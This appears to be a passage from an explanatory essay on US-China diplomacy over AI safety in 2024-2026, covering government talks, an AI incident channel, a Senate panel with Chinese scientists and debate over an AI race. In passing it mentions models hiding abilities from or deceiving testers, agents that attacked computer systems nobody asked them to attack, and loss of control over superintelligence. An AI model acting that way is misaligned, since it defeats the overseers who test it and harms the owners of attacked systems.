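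This was a shrewd choice of subject because Washington and Beijing can both fear an engineered disease without agreeing about AGI or each other's intentions. Biology suits cooperation better than hacking does, because both countries have joined the convention that bans biological weapons, while both have intelligence services that break into foreign networks. If a country's AI model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, its government can either report the flaw or exploit it. Experts still see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

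### The government talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about US restrictions on its technology industry. The two delegations published separate accounts instead of a joint statement. They set no date for a second round, and none took place under Biden. But in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

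A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman described the talks of September 2026 as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Some reports based on his statement leave out the mechanism and simply call the talks the first. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who met in New York for the talks, are far more senior than the officials who went to Geneva.

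On 20 September, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. That resembles the separation the Venice signatories had asked for, and it removed the subject that had divided the delegations in Geneva.

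Xi was in Washington later that week, and both governments then published what they had agreed. In the Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the seventh of eight items establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House version is nearly identical but calls the technology "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

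This went further than Geneva, which had produced neither a channel nor a date. But neither text commits the two countries to register models, audit developers or let anyone verify their claims. The White House did not say what counts as an incident, as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. An alert channel also works only if the government with the problem chooses to use it. That makes it easy to agree on, since neither side has to admit inspectors, but a lack of alerts would not show that nothing had gone wrong.

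The two governments also disagree about the international body that the Venice plan relies on. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

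Bessent described a fuller agenda on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

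Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, which goes beyond the nuclear decisions covered in Lima. He said this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, AsiaOne reported, he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was using a safety risk as a reason to stay ahead, and the Venice request does not address the case of a government that sees its lead as a safety measure.

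Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have reported a separate November session of the AI dialogue or announced that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

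## The 2026 Senate panel: is there a US-China race?

Nearly seven months before the Shenzhen meeting, two of the Chinese scientists, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, had disputed the idea of a race before an American audience. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, invited them to join a discussion at the US Capitol by video. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, also took part. The event lasted about 75 minutes on the evening of 29 April 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Xue's own institute, Tsinghua University I-AIIG, gives the date as 30 April, probably because it was already 7 a.m. that day in Beijing.

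Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) notes that Sanders was breaking with both American parties, which usually describe AI as a race with China. But nobody on his panel defended the race argument, and most of the audience were congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Defenders of the argument responded from outside the event, one of them before it had begun.

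### A system nobody knows how to control

Sanders first asked whether Geoffrey Hinton exaggerates when he puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Tegmark thought the risk was much higher than 20 per cent if development continues without regulation, and Krueger thought it was above 50 per cent if nobody acts. Zeng gave no number but said researchers still lack "scientific evidence and a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid a catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at every task.

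Zeng also argued that a perfectly safe AI may be mathematically impossible. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no set of rules can settle every mathematical question, and Zeng inferred that nobody can guarantee an AI system's safety either. That inference goes too far, because Turing's result means only that no single method can predict what every possible program will do. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and already do for some aircraft and railway software. Zeng's practical advice, to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful, does not depend on the theorems.

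Zeng and Krueger disagreed about what a superintelligence would do. Krueger compared it to an alien species and expected that people would eventually lose even the resources they need to survive. Zeng thought that a better design could produce a "super altruistic" system, and that people could teach it compassion by treating other animals better. He did not explain how a developer would build such a system.

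They did agree that nobody can control such a system today. Tegmark said the winner of a race to build one would have "the honor of being the ones that lose control of earth".

### Xue's case against the race narrative

After Sanders asked what history teaches about cooperation, Xue said he wanted to change "the inaccurate narrative that U.S. and China are engaged in an AI race". Many leading companies are American or Chinese, he said, but a disruptive innovation could change that entirely, as has happened in other industries. He therefore sees the real contest as a global one among developers to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes his full remarks.

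He accepted that the two governments are rivals but thought they could find "safe zones" where their interests overlap. He considered safety one of these because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". He thought scientists from both countries could develop safety standards, technology and protocols together, and he wanted the two governments to help poorer countries get access to AI.

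The claim about the race is the weakest part of Xue's argument. Three months later, he told an interviewer that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop the largest models, according to the translation in Pekingnology (2026). A newcomer may overtake both one day, but for now the two countries lead. Xue also still described a race, but one decided by safety. That would require customers or regulators to reward safety as much as ability, and he did not claim that they do.

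His case for cooperation does not depend on that claim, since rivals can share a danger. But the sentence about one country's safety does not cover the case where a government uses an obedient system against its rivals, and one country may be safe precisely because another is not.

Some Americans also reject the idea that the US and China are in an AI race. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) say that the competition is not a race and is not worth running. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea's popularity partly to technology executives. The day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen cited the threat from China in an essay against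 safety regulation. Such people stood to gain from the idea, though that does not make it false.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that when people treat AI as a contest to win, speed becomes the priority and sharing information becomes politically sensitive. A company that finds its model hiding abilities from testers then has a reason to keep quiet, and a rival may miss the same fault in its own models. Xiao also fears that a government will mistake a malfunction for an attack, and that AI will leave it little time to check.

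### The case for staying ahead

Two weeks after the panel, the American developer Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a detailed defence of the race argument. Anthropic agrees with Xiao that close competition is bad for safety. It expects that if American and Chinese developers are nearly level, they will release models sooner and with less testing, and governments will hesitate to adopt rules that might slow their own side. Xiao's remedy is to stop treating AI as a race, whereas Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to get 12 to 24 months ahead.

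Such a lead would give American companies time to fix safety problems. If a company needed nine months to stop its newest model from deceiving testers, it could wait that long with an 18-month lead over China and still be ahead. But in April, Bessent put the actual lead at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, so the same delay could let a Chinese developer overtake the company.

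American companies also compete with one another. A company that waits nine months may lose its customers to an American rival, even if China is far behind. The US lead therefore helps safety only if the companies agree to wait or the government makes them. But Trump has argued that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States.

A better reason to want a lead is the power AI could give an autocratic government. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and people can refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove that limit, and points to China's use of facial recognition and other monitoring in Xinjiang. It also argues that if a Chinese company had been first to reach the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, China's government would have had first use of them. Nothing Xue or Zeng told the panel answers this. In *The Race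 to What?*, the blogger Bauschard (2026) responds to the most extreme case, in which AI becomes so powerful that it outweighs armies and industry. He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it.

Defenders of the race argument also doubt that China would keep a promise to slow down. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* predicts that China would not match an American slowdown, and that the leading country will set the rules. On the panel, Krueger replied to this kind of objection by saying he did not believe the US government had ever gone to China, explained the danger and proposed stopping. Tegmark added that cooperation does not require trust, citing Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who avoided nuclear war because each knew that the other did not want to die in one.

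That comparison works only if both governments believe the danger is high. A simple model of two evenly matched countries shows why. A country that builds superintelligence has a fixed chance of losing control of it, which is a disaster for both. If the builder keeps control, it dominates the other country. The table gives one country's chance of a bad outcome, either disaster or domination by its rival.

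| Who races | Chance of losing control: 10% | Chance of losing control: 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries | 55% | 75% |
| Only the rival | 100% | 100% |
| Only this country | 10% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% |

Holding back alone is the worst choice in both columns, as defenders of the race argument say. Both countries do better if they both hold back than if they race, as the scientists say. The temptation to cheat falls as the danger rises. If the danger is 10 per cent, a country that breaks the agreement has a 90 per cent chance of dominating its rival, and an ambitious government might take that gamble. At 50 per cent, far fewer governments would. Real governments face more choices than these, and a lead in AI may not bring domination. But the model suggests that an agreement needs reliable verification or shared evidence that the danger is high, and preferably both.

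### The replies from Washington

Before the panel met, Bessent complained that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Taken literally, this rules out the joint standards that Xue later proposed. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

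In an editorial quoted by Pekingnology, the *Washington Post* called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy and said that Zeng and Xue had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. The transcript gives little support for that description of their remarks. Xue listed UN bodies among efforts that were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be", and Zeng recalled briefing the Security Council. They asked instead for cooperation on safety between scientists and between the two countries.

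In his 11 May *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines". Wong recounts that after their summit in Beijing that week, Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. The panel did not put AI on the summit's agenda, since Sanders said at the event that a newspaper had already reported the plan to discuss it.

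Bessent was now defending talks with China. He said in an interview that the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he still called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

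### Amodei's two requests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants China to slow down and also wants its help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

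Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to their speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). But he acknowledged that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026).

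China's commerce ministry took the essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", even though Amodei does not speak for the US government. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called the proposal hostile. He complained that Amodei accepts a global slowdown needs China, yet is trying to hold China back and widen the American lead.

The two requests are logically compatible. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms treaties with it. Agreeing on terms is harder. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work and let the United States keep its lead. China would therefore be agreeing to slow down while behind. If its leaders believe, as many defenders of the race argument do, that the leading country can dominate the others, they have a strong reason to refuse. The Effective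 Altruism Forum essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring this "security dilemma", in which each side takes the other's defensive steps as aggression.

Anthropic expects talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. An article in Lawfare, an American legal and security publication, argued instead that a truce makes more sense when the contest is closer, because it would preserve the balance of power. The events of 2026 fit the second view at least as well. Bessent estimated that the US lead was only a few months, yet the two governments set up a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel. These steps are modest, though, and a promise to limit capabilities would be a much harder test.

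### Whom the scientists speak for

Critics also questioned the guests' independence. Stoll wrote in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that Xue and Zeng were "closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party". Both men advise the Chinese government on AI. Zeng told the panel that scientists should keep "a very independent role" and speak from science rather than interest. But neither man mentioned the Chinese state's use of AI for surveillance and repression, and nobody asked them about it. Xue described Chinese regulation as adaptive and balanced, but admitted "weaknesses and problems here and there".

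At the end of July, Xue gave an interview to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. He was at least as blunt about the danger as he had been in Washington. In Pekingnology's translation, he called loss of control the most concerning risk and said people must keep ultimate control of AI. He also wanted to avoid a stage where AI keeps improving itself without engineers, which is close to the first of the Beijing red lines.

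In April he had asked the two countries to work together, but now he said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States, and that this made China's leadership "all the more important". He praised Xi's vision and foresight, and defended a new international AI organisation that China had initiated, saying it would complement the United Nations.

Xue is probably giving his own view of the danger, since he gives the same warning to American senators and to readers of the party newspaper. His views on which country should lead are hard to tell apart from his government's. Xiao also leans toward the government's position. In May, Xiao (2026) wrote in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that both countries were responsible for reducing the risks, but he asked only Washington to change its mindset.

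Beijing would gain if Americans gave up the race argument, because that argument is one of the main justifications for restricting chip sales. American companies have interests too. In response to Amodei's essay, Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. These interests are a reason to check what each side leaves out. Xue, for example, leaves out surveillance, and Bessent leaves out competition between American companies.

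### Disagreement and official echoes in China

In 2024, *The Economist* identified Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, and Yin Hejun, the science and technology minister, as two leading opponents of restraint in China. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) cites that report but judges that "more safety-minded voices seem to be winning out for now". Brakel was policy director of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that favours cooperation with China, and his judgement is now two years old. Counting the scientists' signatures would also be a poor way to judge which side is stronger, because a minister has powers that a professor lacks.

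Senior Chinese officials sometimes sound like the scientists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns about superintelligence, collected examples in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries", a phrase close to one in the Oxford statement of 2023. In July 2026, Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control and to keep AI "always under human control". MIRI was looking for promising signals, so its collection does not include Zhu and Yin.

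Chinese officials may not have taken this language from the scientists. China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", three months before the first IDAIS meeting. Advisers such as Xue may have influenced officials earlier and by other routes, including the ethical norms of 2021. But the ruling party also has its own reasons to fear AI it cannot control, since it tolerates no rival centre of power.
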